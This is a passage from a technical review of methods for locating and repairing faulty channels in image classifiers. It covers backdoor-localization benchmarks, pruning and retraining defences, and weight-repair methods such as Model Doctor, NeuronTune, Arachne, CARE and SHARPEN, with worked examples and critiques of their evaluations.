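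A successful repair is also weak evidence that a method found the right filters. Between the smallest and largest planted sets, CLP's overlap fell from 82% to 19%, but the ASRD after fine-tuning its selection fell only from 93 to 83 points. The published comparison doesn't include fine-tuning of random filters, so it is unclear how much of this benefit would come from fine-tuning any selection. The closest substitute is deepmufl's result with 5% of the filters planted. Its overlap was near chance, at 3.2%, but fine-tuning its selection still reduced the attack's success by 39 points.

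### An answer key based on activations

The answer key doesn't have to be a list of the filters that someone changed. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a measure from earlier research, the average change in a channel's activation when the trigger appears:

trigger-activated change(k) = average over images of [activation of k with the trigger − activation of k without it]

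This approach works for any backdoor with a known trigger, regardless of which part of the network the attack changed. Iwahana and colleagues report that the scores of existing localization methods often agree poorly with the approach's results.

The two keys can label the same channel differently. If a planted filter in an early layer sends an abnormal signal to a healthy filter in a later one, the later channel's activation changes too. The activation key counts that channel as part of the backdoor, but the BDefects4NN list doesn't. The activation key is more useful for tracing how the error reaches the output, and the BDefects4NN list is more useful for finding the weights that an attacker altered.

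A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate the changes in the layer before the output. For each class c, they look for the smallest change s that would make the network assign every image in a sample to that class:

minimize ½ · (sum of squares of s), subject to [w(c) − w(j)] · (x + s) + b(c) − b(j) ≥ 0 for every image and every other class j

Here x is the list of activations for an image, w(c) and w(j) are the final weights for the two classes, and b(c) and b(j) are their constants. The paper omits the constants from this condition. An unusually small s suggests that class c is the attacker's target. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the estimate closely matched the true activation changes.

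Everyday errors have no trigger to add or remove. The nearest equivalent would be pairs of images that differ in one feature, such as the same house with and without snow.

### Are ordinary faults confined to a few channels?

A backdoor fault is concentrated in chosen filters by design. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied faults that networks learn from misleading training images, which is closer to how everyday errors arise. In one experiment, they added a small digit to the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit almost always indicated the correct class, so the network could read it instead of learning to recognize the object. A ResNet-18 trained on these photographs had an error rate of 25.3% when tested with random digits, compared with 4.3% for a network trained with random digits.

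Two tests divided each network into six blocks of layers and varied which images each block learned from. In the first test, one block came from a network trained entirely on the misleading images, and the other five learned from images with random digits. In ResNet-18, no block brought back more than 5.1% of the added errors. In the second test, one block came from a network trained entirely on images with random digits, and the other five adapted to it while learning from the misleading images. The most effective ResNet-18 block removed 66% of the added errors. Some blocks therefore mattered much more than others, but none accounted for the whole fault.

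This counts against searching for such faults in a single layer, as FP and NC do. The faults could still lie in a small group of filters spread over many layers, like the planted sets in BDefects4NN, because Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't separately test the many filters in each block.

In the second test, where the earlier blocks could adapt to the final layer, that layer removed only 2.7% of ResNet-18's added errors. But when the researchers took all the earlier blocks from a network trained entirely on the misleading images and let only the final layer learn from images with random digits, about three-quarters of the added errors disappeared in both ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Much of the fault was therefore in how the final layer weighted the channels, and a method that ranks only convolutional filters can't find a fault there.

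Some evidence from language models suggests that learned faults can be concentrated in a small share of neurons. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) examines models that had seen benchmark questions during training. Intervening on 5,000 neurons, 1.4% of those in Llama2-7B, lowered the accuracy of such a model to about that of an uncontaminated one and hardly affected the uncontaminated model. Memorizing test questions is a narrower fault than confusing two breeds of dog, so it may involve fewer neurons.

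### Newer benchmarks

More recent studies also plant or collect faults, but they mostly label something other than channels. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) includes seeded and real faults, labelled by design choice and layer, such as a wrong activation function in layers 1 and 3. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch in photographs of ships and checks how much of the attribution falls on the patch's pixels. A method could pass that test without identifying which channels respond to the patch.

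Other studies start from a known misleading feature but have no independent list of the units that carry it. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) labels a neuron a "shortcut neuron" if it both matters to the real-or-fake decision and reacts strongly to the forgery technique. Because these two criteria define the shortcut neurons, they can't also be used to check whether the right neurons were selected.

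*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses chest X-rays in which every training case of a collapsed lung also has a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. A separate network finds features, which are combinations of activations. An AI agent then looks at the five images that most activate each feature and judges from them how misleading the feature is, on a scale from 0 (real evidence of disease) to 10 (clearly misleading).

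Even when the faulty channels aren't known, researchers can check whether a selection is stable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes such checks for language models, and most of them would also work for channels. The study treats a selection as doubtful if it changes too much with the choice of data (an average Jaccard index below 0.7), or if more than about 30% of the selected neurons are closely correlated with neurons outside the selection. It also compares the effects of intervening on the selected neurons and on equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers. A method that fails these checks is unreliable, but one that passes could still consistently select the wrong channels.

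## Can the diagnosis guide pruning and retraining?

Pruning removes a channel permanently, whereas a developer who switches one off to test an image can switch it back on for the next. Levin and colleagues corrected at most 12% of their network's errors by switching off filters, but they chose a new set of filters for each image. Pruning removes the same set for every image, which also affects the images that the network used to classify correctly.

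### The cost of a removal

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and pruning a suspicious channel corrects 12 of its 100 errors. Overall accuracy rises only if the pruning breaks fewer than 12 of the 900 correct answers, or about 1.3%. In general,

change in accuracy = (share of errors corrected) · (1 − accuracy) − (share of correct answers broken) · accuracy

The test gets stricter as the network becomes more accurate. At 99% accuracy, pruning that corrects 12% of the errors raises accuracy only if it breaks fewer than about 0.12% of the correct answers. An image that moves from one wrong label to another doesn't affect either count.

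When pruning changes only a few answers, a net gain may be due to chance. If pruning a channel corrects 12 answers and breaks 5, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time even if each changed answer were equally likely to be corrected or broken. With 12 corrected, that figure falls below 5% only if pruning breaks no more than 3. The developer also needs to count corrected and broken answers on images that weren't used to choose the channel.

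Channels often fail this test because several classes depend on them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing one channel that responds to beds lowered a scene classifier's accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. With 200 test photographs for each of 365 classes, that is a net loss of roughly 150 correct answers. About half of that loss came from two classes: youth hostels, where accuracy fell by 23 percentage points (46 photographs), and bedrooms, where it fell by 15 (30 photographs). Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

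The limit is tighter when several classes share a channel, such as the one for snow. Suppose the 1,000 images consist of ten classes with 90 correct answers each, and the 12 corrected errors are all houses labelled "ski resort". If only ski resorts depend on the snow channel, pruning it raises accuracy as long as it breaks no more than 11 of their 90 correct answers, or 12%. If glaciers, igloos and mountains depend on it too, the limit is still 11, but out of 360 correct answers, or 3%. A channel that contributes a lot to an error usually has strong weights towards some class, so the most suspicious channels are often among those whose removal breaks the most correct answers.

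*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none. Removing a unit sometimes improved accuracy on some classes while lowering it for the network as a whole, so testing only the class with the errors would hide the damage. Retraining for one pass through the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy, so how much accuracy pruning sacrifices depends heavily on whether the developer retrains afterwards.

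Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether the diagnosis helped. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) reported that, after fine-tuning, networks with randomly pruned filters performed not much worse than networks pruned by any of several scoring rules. A network that recovers well after losing the channels flagged by the diagnosis might therefore have recovered just as well after losing others. To show that the diagnosis helped, researchers need to compare the result with pruning random channels from the same layers and retraining in the same way.

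### Backdoors are the favourable case

The channels that carry a backdoor may do nothing on ordinary images, so pruning them can leave accuracy on those images almost unchanged. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean images through backdoored networks and recorded each channel's average activation in the last convolutional layer. They then pruned the channels one by one, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than 4 percentage points.

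The pruning has three phases. It first removes channels that neither clean images nor the trigger activate, which affects neither accuracy nor the attack. It then removes channels that only the trigger activates, so the attack weakens while accuracy holds. Finally, it removes channels that clean images need, and accuracy falls. By the time pruning stopped, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digit recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

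This defence works well, but it identifies the channels responsible for the backdoor only crudely. The attacks failed only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the backdoor. The stopping rule uses clean accuracy because the defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't tell when the attack stops working.

An attacker can also build a backdoor that uses the same channels as ordinary images, as Liu and colleagues did, so that pruning the dormant channels doesn't remove it. Their defense was to prune and then fine-tune on clean images, which in the best case reduced the attack's success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Pruning shared channels is harmful in BDefects4NN too, where removing exactly the planted filters lowered accuracy by 46 points when they made up a fifth of every layer.

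Newer defences try to identify the shared channels and leave them alone. According to Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, fine-tuning has generally worked better than pruning against backdoors, partly because pruning methods struggle to find the right components. Their own method learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel, a and s, and uses them to build two versions of the network:

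mask = step(a) + s · step(1 − a)

inverse mask = step(1 − a) + s · step(a)

Here "step" is a steep curve that is close to 0 below one half and close to 1 above it. Both masks keep the channel if s is close to 1, and only one keeps it if s is close to 0. The mask is meant to remove channels that only the backdoor uses, and the inverse mask is meant to remove channels that only ordinary classification needs. Both are meant to keep the channels that the backdoor and ordinary classification share.

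A defender who doesn't have the trigger has to create a substitute. The method alters clean images until the full network and the inverse-masked network, which lacks the ordinary channels, make the same mistake on them. Such a mistake probably depends on the backdoor's channels or the shared ones. The method then adjusts the mask until the pruned network labels the altered images correctly. Dunnett and colleagues report results better than those of earlier pruning methods and competitive with the best fine-tuning. Their pruned networks were also better at restoring the correct labels for images with the trigger, which matters more for correcting errors than just stopping the attacker's label from appearing.

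Pruning for everyday faults cannot rely on dormant channels. *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning* (2025) removes channels that respond to the surrounding skin instead of the lesion, because they could make a diagnosis depend on skin tone. The pruning proceeds in rounds and stops when the next channel responds mainly to the lesion. The study illustrates this with activation maps for five pruned channels. Such maps show where a channel responds but not how many correct diagnoses depend on it, so the stopping rule does not remove the need to count those diagnoses.

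### Pruning by relevance scores

Most pruning research aims to make networks smaller and faster rather than to correct errors. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) scores filters by relevance propagation, removes the least relevant ones and fine-tunes if necessary. Some diagnostic methods use the same kind of score but look for the filters with the highest values. A filter with almost no relevance contributes little to correct or wrong answers, so removing it does little harm but rarely corrects anything. A developer who wants to correct errors has to prune filters that contribute heavily to the margin on failing images, and can't assume that removing those will do as little harm.

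Relevance pruning offers one lesson here, that the scores go out of date as filters are removed. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) notes that removing filters changes how relevance flows through the rest of the network, and aims to prevent the cascading loss of accuracy that can follow. In the two-channel example, removing A lowers the output by 0.5 while B is still there, but by 1 once B is gone. If a developer prunes from a fixed list of suspicious channels, the scores are correct only for the first removal.

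### What removal does to the remaining channels

Pruning a channel also disturbs the channels that receive its output. Batch normalization subtracts a stored average from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both measured during training. Suppose a later channel has a stored average of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 2, and the pruned channel contributed 2 to that average. After pruning, the later channel averages 3, so its normalized average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1 instead of 0. If a ReLU follows, it cuts off much of the signal, even though that channel's own weights are unchanged.

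Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, studied an extreme form of this problem. They removed up to 90% of a network's weights, starting with the smallest across the whole network, without retraining. Within one layer, some channels kept most of their variation from image to image, while others lost almost all of it. A common remedy multiplies the whole layer by one factor to restore its average variance. The most damaged channels inflate that factor, which then also amplifies channels that needed no correction.

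Their method computes a factor for each channel from 64 training images:

raw factor(k) = √(variance before pruning / variance after pruning)

final factor(k) = 1 + s(k) · [raw factor(k) − 1], with s(k) = variance after pruning / (variance after pruning + median variance in the layer)

The weight s(k) is close to 0 for a channel that has nearly gone silent, so the method leaves that channel alone, on the view that amplifying it would mostly amplify noise. An invented layer with three channels shows the difference:

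| Channel | Variance before | Variance after | One factor for the layer | Raw factor | Final factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4 | 4 | 1.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakened | 4 | 1 | 1.55 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nearly silent | 4 | 0.0001 | 1.55 | 200 | 1.02 |

The method can also shift each channel's bias to restore the channel's original average, and it then remeasures the batch normalization statistics. A ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed reached 55.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, compared with 41.0% using the single factor per layer and 28.0% using only new normalization statistics.

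How much of the damage a correction can undo varies from layer to layer. Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Repairability*, measure this as a ratio:

unrepaired share = distortion of activations after correction / distortion before correction

In a layer with a ratio of 0.25, the correction recovers three-quarters of what pruning distorted, while a ratio above 1 means that the correction increased the distortion. When 95% of a ResNet-18's weights were pruned, taking more of them from layers with low ratios gave 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.9% for a standard rule based on the layers' shapes. At 90%, a simpler rule did slightly better (79.1% against 77.4%), and at 97.5%, every rule gave close to 10% accuracy, which is the level of random guessing.

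Removing a few suspicious channels is a much smaller change than removing 90% of the weights, so correcting the normalization statistics should repair a larger share of the damage. A developer should therefore make this correction before counting broken answers. Otherwise, the count includes answers that broke only because the statistics were out of date, and a channel worth pruning might fail the test. Because the correction restores the original network's statistics, the developer should compute it from ordinary images on which the suspected fault has little effect.

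### Model Doctor

A developer can retrain the network so that each class relies less on channels it shouldn't need, instead of removing channels. *Model Doctor* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes its version of this method as the first fully automatic tool for diagnosing and correcting convolutional classifiers.

The diagnosis measures how sensitive a class score is to each channel:

sensitivity(c,k) = sum over positions of |∂score(c)/∂A(k,i,j)|

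They average this over about 100 images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, using ten copies of each image's activations with slight random noise. These averages form the class's profile. In the last few layers, each class is sensitive to a small number of channels and hardly at all to the rest.

The treatment continues training the finished network with an extra penalty on each training image:

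penalty = sum of sensitivity(predicted class, k) over channels outside the profile + sum of sensitivity(runner-up class, k) over all channels

A channel is outside the profile if its average sensitivity is below a threshold. The runner-up is the class with the second-highest confidence. In the main experiments, the penalty applies only to the last convolutional layer because it helped less in earlier layers. An optional second penalty discourages sensitivity to the background, but someone has to outline the objects in some of the images first.

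The paper doesn't discuss what this design implies for a network that averages its last channels and applies one linear layer. In such a network, the gradient of a class score at every position of channel k is w(c,k) divided by the number of positions. The sensitivity is therefore |w(c,k)| for every image, provided the calculation uses the scores before their conversion to probabilities and the activations that enter the average. Feng and colleagues observed that the sensitivities for a single confident image look almost the same as the class profile. In this type of network they must, even for a misclassified image, so the profile can't show what went wrong on that image. The penalty then just shrinks the final weights, and the filters change only through the ordinary training loss.

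In the four-channel example, the wrong class has weights of 0.9, 0.1, 1.2 and 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 its profile contains channels 1 and 3. When the network misclassifies the image, the first part of the penalty applies to channels 2 and 4, whose weights total 0.5, but not to channel 3, which caused the error. The runner-up is the true class, so the second part penalizes all of the true class's weights, which total 2.5. On that image, the penalty therefore works against correcting the error, and only the ordinary loss opposes it. The penalty can help only through correctly classified images on which the wrong class is the runner-up, because there the second part penalizes channel 3's weight of 1.2 towards the wrong class.

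Accuracy improved, whatever the mechanism. The table shows results for ResNet-50 with the channel penalty alone, averaged over three runs. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.73 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.33 | 0.15 |
| SVHN | 94.81 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.85 | 0.54 |
| STL-10 | 82.14 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.08 | 0.95 |
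| Mini-ImageNet, ten classes at a time | 90.25 | 3.59 |
| Mini-ImageNet, all 100 classes | 81.35 | 3.88 |

According to the abstract, 16 networks gained 1% to 5%. That range is fairly accurate for mini-ImageNet, where the channel penalty added 1.8 to 5.5 points on the ten-class subsets. But on CIFAR-10, 13 of the 16 networks gained less than one point, and on MNIST, SVHN and STL-10, none gained a full point. For ResNet-50, the penalty cut errors by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and by over a third on the ten-class subsets, so the smaller room for improvement on CIFAR-10 doesn't fully explain the difference.

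It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues report no network that received the same extra training without the penalty. They state that every network had already reached its best accuracy under the original training, which suggests that more of it would not have helped. But restarting a finished network's training with its original settings could itself affect accuracy, and only a control could show how much. A second control could penalize the same number of randomly chosen channels. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from making the final layer sparser, and the profiles would be unnecessary.

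For most networks, the results also give only the net change in accuracy, not how many errors the treatment corrected and how many correct answers it turned into errors. For VGG-16 on ten classes, the gains were larger for the classes with lower accuracy. The background penalty worked better than the channel penalty for this network when objects were outlined in enough images. With 1,000 outlined images, it raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the channel penalty. However, the background penalty lowered accuracy on most datasets of small images.

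Feng and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the remaining errors is that difficult images depend on different channels from normal ones. Building the profile from confident images risks leaving those channels out. A snowy house, for example, may need channels that ordinary houses don't, and a penalty on everything outside the profile would discourage their use. Some of the same researchers have since applied the approach to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, in *Transformer Doctor* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

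### Suppressing channels tied to misleading features

More recent work targets a narrower fault, which is reliance on spurious features. A spurious feature appears with a class in the training images but isn't part of what defines the class, such as the water behind a waterbird. A network that relies on the water does well on typical images but badly on waterbirds photographed on land. Researchers usually measure this fault with worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and feature.

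Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for the channels involved by comparing failures with successes. They work with the numbers that enter the final layer, which in a ResNet are the channel averages. For each class and channel, they compute

spuriousness(k) = median activation on misclassified images of the class − median activation on correctly classified images of the class

If the result is above zero for any class, they set the channel to zero for all classes and retrain only the final layer, with equal numbers of images from each class. They then repeat the two steps. The comparison uses images that the network wasn't trained on, because it may have memorized the ones it was. Worst-group accuracy on bird photographs was 92.2% with these images and 78.0% with the training images.

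Unlike *Model Doctor*, this study includes networks that received the same retraining without the suppression. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The birds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and the faces are labelled by hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature. The last two columns are for text classifiers.

| Network | Birds | Faces | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
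|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Retrained without suppression | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Retrained with suppression | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |

Suppression clearly helps on both sets of images, but retraining alone accounts for about half of the improvement on birds and nearly all of it on online comments. Without the middle row, a reader would credit the diagnosis with 10 extra points on the birds and 24 on the comments. The results in *Model Doctor* don't rule out that a similar share of its gains comes from retraining.

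The method identifies faulty channels imprecisely because its default threshold is zero. A channel unrelated to the errors is about as likely to have a higher median on the failures as on the successes. With two classes, and assuming the two comparisons are independent, such a channel has roughly a 75% chance of exceeding the threshold for at least one class. The suppression may therefore remove many harmless channels along with the spurious ones, and the comparison above doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right channels from the benefit of having fewer channels.

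It also breaks more answers than it corrects overall. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4% for birds and from 95.6% to 92.0% for faces, which for faces means 36 more errors in every 1,000 images. Zheng and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for higher accuracy on the worst group. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of the errors. A developer who cares most about the group that the network handles worst should give that group's images more weight when counting corrected and broken answers.

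Partial suppression didn't help in a variant that retrained on half of the held-out face images. Setting the channels to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, while multiplying them by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% with no suppression. This is probably because the final layer can undo the reduction during retraining. If a channel shrinks to a fifth of its size, a weight five times as large restores its contribution, but no weight can restore a channel that is always zero.

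*Let Samples Speak* (2025) instead learns how far to suppress each channel. It transforms a channel's value x into

t(x) = w · (x − b) + b

The channel is unchanged when w = 1 and outputs the constant b, whatever the image, when w = 0. The method chooses w and b to move each class's images close to an estimate of what their average would be without the spurious correlation. In a simplified case with one spurious channel, one channel for the real feature and some noise, the best solution keeps the real feature and sets w to 0 for the rest. Replacing a channel with a suitable constant also disturbs the following layer less than setting it to zero, because the constant can preserve the channel's average, as the correction after pruning does.

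All of these methods work best if the spurious and real features occupy different channels, and there is some theoretical support for this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that can learn an easy spurious feature and a harder real one. In its experiments, when the strength of the spurious correlation stayed fixed, the network split into separate groups of neurons for the two features. The study suggests that retraining the final layer works by giving more weight to the group that learned the real feature. A two-layer network on an artificial problem is far simpler than a ResNet, where a snow channel can be spurious for houses and essential for ski resorts. Even in the simple network, the neurons for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned the real one. Retraining the final layer can reduce their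 influence, but it does not change the weights that detect the spurious feature.

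## Can the weights of suspicious channels be repaired directly?

A developer can change selected weights in any layer of a trained network instead of retraining only the final layer. Repair methods search for new weights that correct the network's output on failing images and keep its output correct on passing ones.

These two goals often conflict, so the search needs a single number for how well a set of weights meets both. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, use

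fitness = sum over passing images of score(image) + α · sum over failing images of score(image)

"Passing" and "failing" describe how the original network classified an image. An image scores 1 if the altered network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if it doesn't. If the loss on a failing image drops from 3 to 1, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the score can guide the search before the predicted label changes. Greater confidence on a correctly classified image doesn't raise its score.

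The factor α determines how many passing images the search may break for each failing image it corrects. At the default value of 10, correcting one failing image outweighs breaking nine passing ones if all misclassified images have the same loss. A developer who weighs corrected and broken answers equally would need an α of 1.

### Arachne

A search over every weight would be slow, so Arachne first selects about a dozen. It selects individual weights, not whole filters, and computes two numbers for each. One is the size of the loss gradient, |∂loss/∂w|. The other is the forward impact, an estimate of how much the weight influences the output:

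forward impact(i,j) = [a(i) · w(i,j) / sum over inputs l of a(l) · w(l,j)] · ∂output/∂a(j)

Here w(i,j) is the weight connecting unit i to unit j in the next layer, and a(i) is the average activation of unit i. The part in brackets is the weight's share of the input to unit j. If a weight supplies 30% of that input and the gradient is 2, its forward impact is 0.6.

Arachne computes both numbers on the failing images and on an equally large random sample of passing ones, then combines them:

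ratio = value on failing images / (1 + value on passing images)

It keeps every weight for which no other weight is better on both ratios. In three small networks, this left 8 to 14 weights on average.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison with passing images, because gradients for single weights are often far below 1. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.05 on both groups, and another has 0.04 on failing images and 0 on passing ones. Their ratios are 0.048 and 0.04, so the first weight ranks higher even though it matters equally to both groups.

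Arachne then searches for new values by differential evolution, which needs no gradients. It starts with 100 candidates, each a list of values for the selected weights. It draws these values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the same layer, so the search doesn't start from the trained values. For each candidate, it picks three others at random and computes

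new value = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃)

for about 70% of the weights, where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The result replaces the old candidate if its fitness is at least as high. The steps are large while the candidates differ widely and shrink as they become more alike. The search ends after 100 generations, or sooner if the best candidate stays the same for ten.

Arachne works best on one kind of misclassification at a time. In a small CIFAR-10 network with a single convolutional layer, it corrected 83% of the cats misclassified as dogs in the images it used for the repair. It also corrected 71% of these errors in images it hadn't used, so the repair generalized beyond the original images.

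However, the repair mostly moved the boundary between the two classes. On the unused images, about 500 per class, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points (roughly 200 images) and accuracy on dogs fell by 37 (roughly 185). With α set to 1, the changes were only 5.7 and 3.8 points. Levin and colleagues' test of adjusted filters could not rule out this kind of trade between two classes.

Sohn and colleagues also applied Arachne to a network that misjudged the gender of women's faces more often than men's. The error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, but the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. Since fewer than a quarter of the photographs show women, the repaired network made more mistakes overall. A developer might accept that to narrow the gap between the groups, but the repair caused harm comparable to the harm it removed.

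### CARE

CARE chooses what to repair by intervening on each unit, meaning a channel's activation or a neuron in a fully connected layer. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, hold the unit at a fixed value β, run a sample of inputs through the network and average a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

effect(unit, β) = average of y over the inputs, with the unit held at β

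For a backdoor, y is the network's output for the attacker's class, while for an ordinary error it could be the margin. In the four-channel example, holding channel 3 at 0, 1.5 and 3 gives margins of −0.65, 0.85 and 2.35. Holding channel 1 at the same values gives 1.05, 0.90 and 0.75, so channel 3 has the larger effect and pushes towards the error. Ablation is the case where β is zero. Other values can reveal a unit that causes errors only when it is very active, but they may also create combinations of activations that no real image would produce.

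CARE selects the 10% of units with the largest effects and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimization. Each of 20 candidates has a position, which is a list of weight values, and a velocity, which determines its next move:

velocity ← 0.8 · velocity + r₁ · (own best position − position) + r₂ · (best position of any candidate − position)

position ← position + velocity

The factors r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. According to the paper, every candidate starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Taken literally, this would make all the differences zero and no candidate would ever move, so the program must spread them out somehow. The search minimizes

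(1 − α) · unwanted behaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

In this formula, a larger α protects accuracy, whereas in Arachne's it favours correcting errors.

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three convolutional networks with backdoors. It reduced the attacks' success rate from over 98% to under 1%, while accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points and rose slightly in one network. But they repaired only the fully connected layers, reasoning that convolutional layers tend to extract local features. The results show that changes near the output can disable a backdoor, but not whether CARE can repair the filters that detect the trigger.

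### SHARPEN

SHARPEN narrows the search in two steps, from layers to units, using the Deep SHAP scores described earlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, demonstrate it on a backdoor. They run the same triggered image through the faulty network and a clean one, and compare each activation's contribution to a chosen output:

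layer score = average over the layer's activations of |contribution in the faulty network − contribution in the clean network|

In a VGG-16, the last two fully connected layers scored highest, and two of the last three convolutional layers scored fairly high. Within the selected layers, SHARPEN ranks individual activations by the same absolute difference. In a convolutional layer, it traces each activation back to the filter that produced it, then looks for the filter weights that contributed most of the activation. In the paper's example, a weight of 0.73 multiplied by an input of 1.62 contributes 1.18, so the weight is a candidate for repair if the other products are smaller.

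The absolute difference does not show whether a channel's response rose or fell. SHARPEN flagged one channel that responded strongly to the object in the clean network but only weakly in the faulty one. This channel had lost a useful response, so it needed to be strengthened rather than removed.

The clean network makes this diagnosis unusually easy. The researchers trained a network for 100 passes through the data, then added triggered images equal to a tenth of the training set and trained for ten more passes to create the backdoor. The clean network is the version from before the attack, so the differences between the two come from those ten passes. A developer who had the clean network could use it instead of repairing the faulty one, but for an ordinary error there is usually no earlier version without the fault. Sun and colleagues describe the general idea as comparing failing inputs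 with a benign set, but their scoring formulas and algorithm require both networks. Without a clean network, the developer must choose a reference set, with the difficulties that involves.

To adjust the weights, SHARPEN uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws a set of possible changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the best. It also learns which changes work well together. If raising one weight while lowering another tends to give good results, later samples combine those two changes more often. The ranking minimizes

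D = w₁ · (fault after / fault before) + w₂ · (accuracy lost) + w₃ · (activation distance after / distance before) + w₄ · (sum of squared weight changes)

The activation distance measures how far the repaired network's activations on failing inputs are from the original network's activations on benign ones. The last term keeps the changes small.

The table shows average results. All changes are relative, so a 5% fall in accuracy from 90% means 85.5%.

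| Fault | Network | Change in the fault measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | VGG-13 | −98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoors | ResNet-18 | −100.0% | +4.7% |
| Backdoors | VGG-16 | −91.9% | −5.3% |
| Adversarial inputs | VGG-13 | −95.0% | −0.7% |
| Adversarial inputs | ResNet-18 | −99.8% | −0.4% |
| Unfairness | Two fully connected networks | −78.1% | −1.8% |

The largest accuracy loss was 11.3%, for one of the three backdoors in VGG-16. Part of the gain for ResNet-18 comes from recovering accuracy lost to the attack, since the backdoored versions had accuracies of 86% to 88%, compared with 99% for the version used in the adversarial test.

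These faults all differ from ordinary errors. Adversarial inputs are images with small changes designed to cause a mistake, and here they all led to the same wrong class, as the backdoors did. Lowering that class's score could therefore correct many of these mistakes at once, while ordinary errors involve many pairs of classes. The adversarial images were also designed to fool the original network, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could fool the repaired one with new images. The unfairness tests used tables of income and credit data, and networks that have no channels.

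Sun and colleagues also ran two earlier repair methods on the same backdoors. One of them, AI-Lancet (2021), traces a fault by comparing features, then reverses the sign of the selected neurons' values. It fully removed one backdoor from VGG-13, but accuracy fell from 86% to about 24%, a relative drop of 71.6%. This crude change may suit neurons that serve only the backdoor, but not those that also serve normal classification.

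INNER (2024) probes the network's internal features to find faulty neurons, then optimizes their weights. SHARPEN's largest reported lead over the best earlier method, 10.56%, is over INNER on ResNet-18. That figure is unreliable because the comparison lists a 19.86% accuracy gain for INNER on a network that started at 86.89%, which would put its accuracy above 100%. On the other two networks, SHARPEN led the next-best method by 4.6 and 3.5 points on a score that subtracts lost accuracy from the reduction in the fault.

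### Does local repair beat retraining?

Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with Apricot, which trains extra copies of a network on parts of the training data and uses them to guide changes to the original's weights. Across five networks and three confusions in each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors in held-out images, and Apricot corrected 10.2%. Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes, and Apricot took 1.6 to 9.6 hours. But Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, and the researchers had shortened its training to save time. When the methods targeted the most common confusion in one CIFAR-10 network, Apricot raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

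A broader comparison favoured retraining. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on five image datasets, with a different network for each dataset. Whole-model methods retrain or fine-tune all the weights, often on extra or specially selected images. Layer-level methods change chosen layers, and neuron-level methods, including Arachne, CARE and INNER, change selected weights. Some earlier studies had used test images for repair, so this one used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test.

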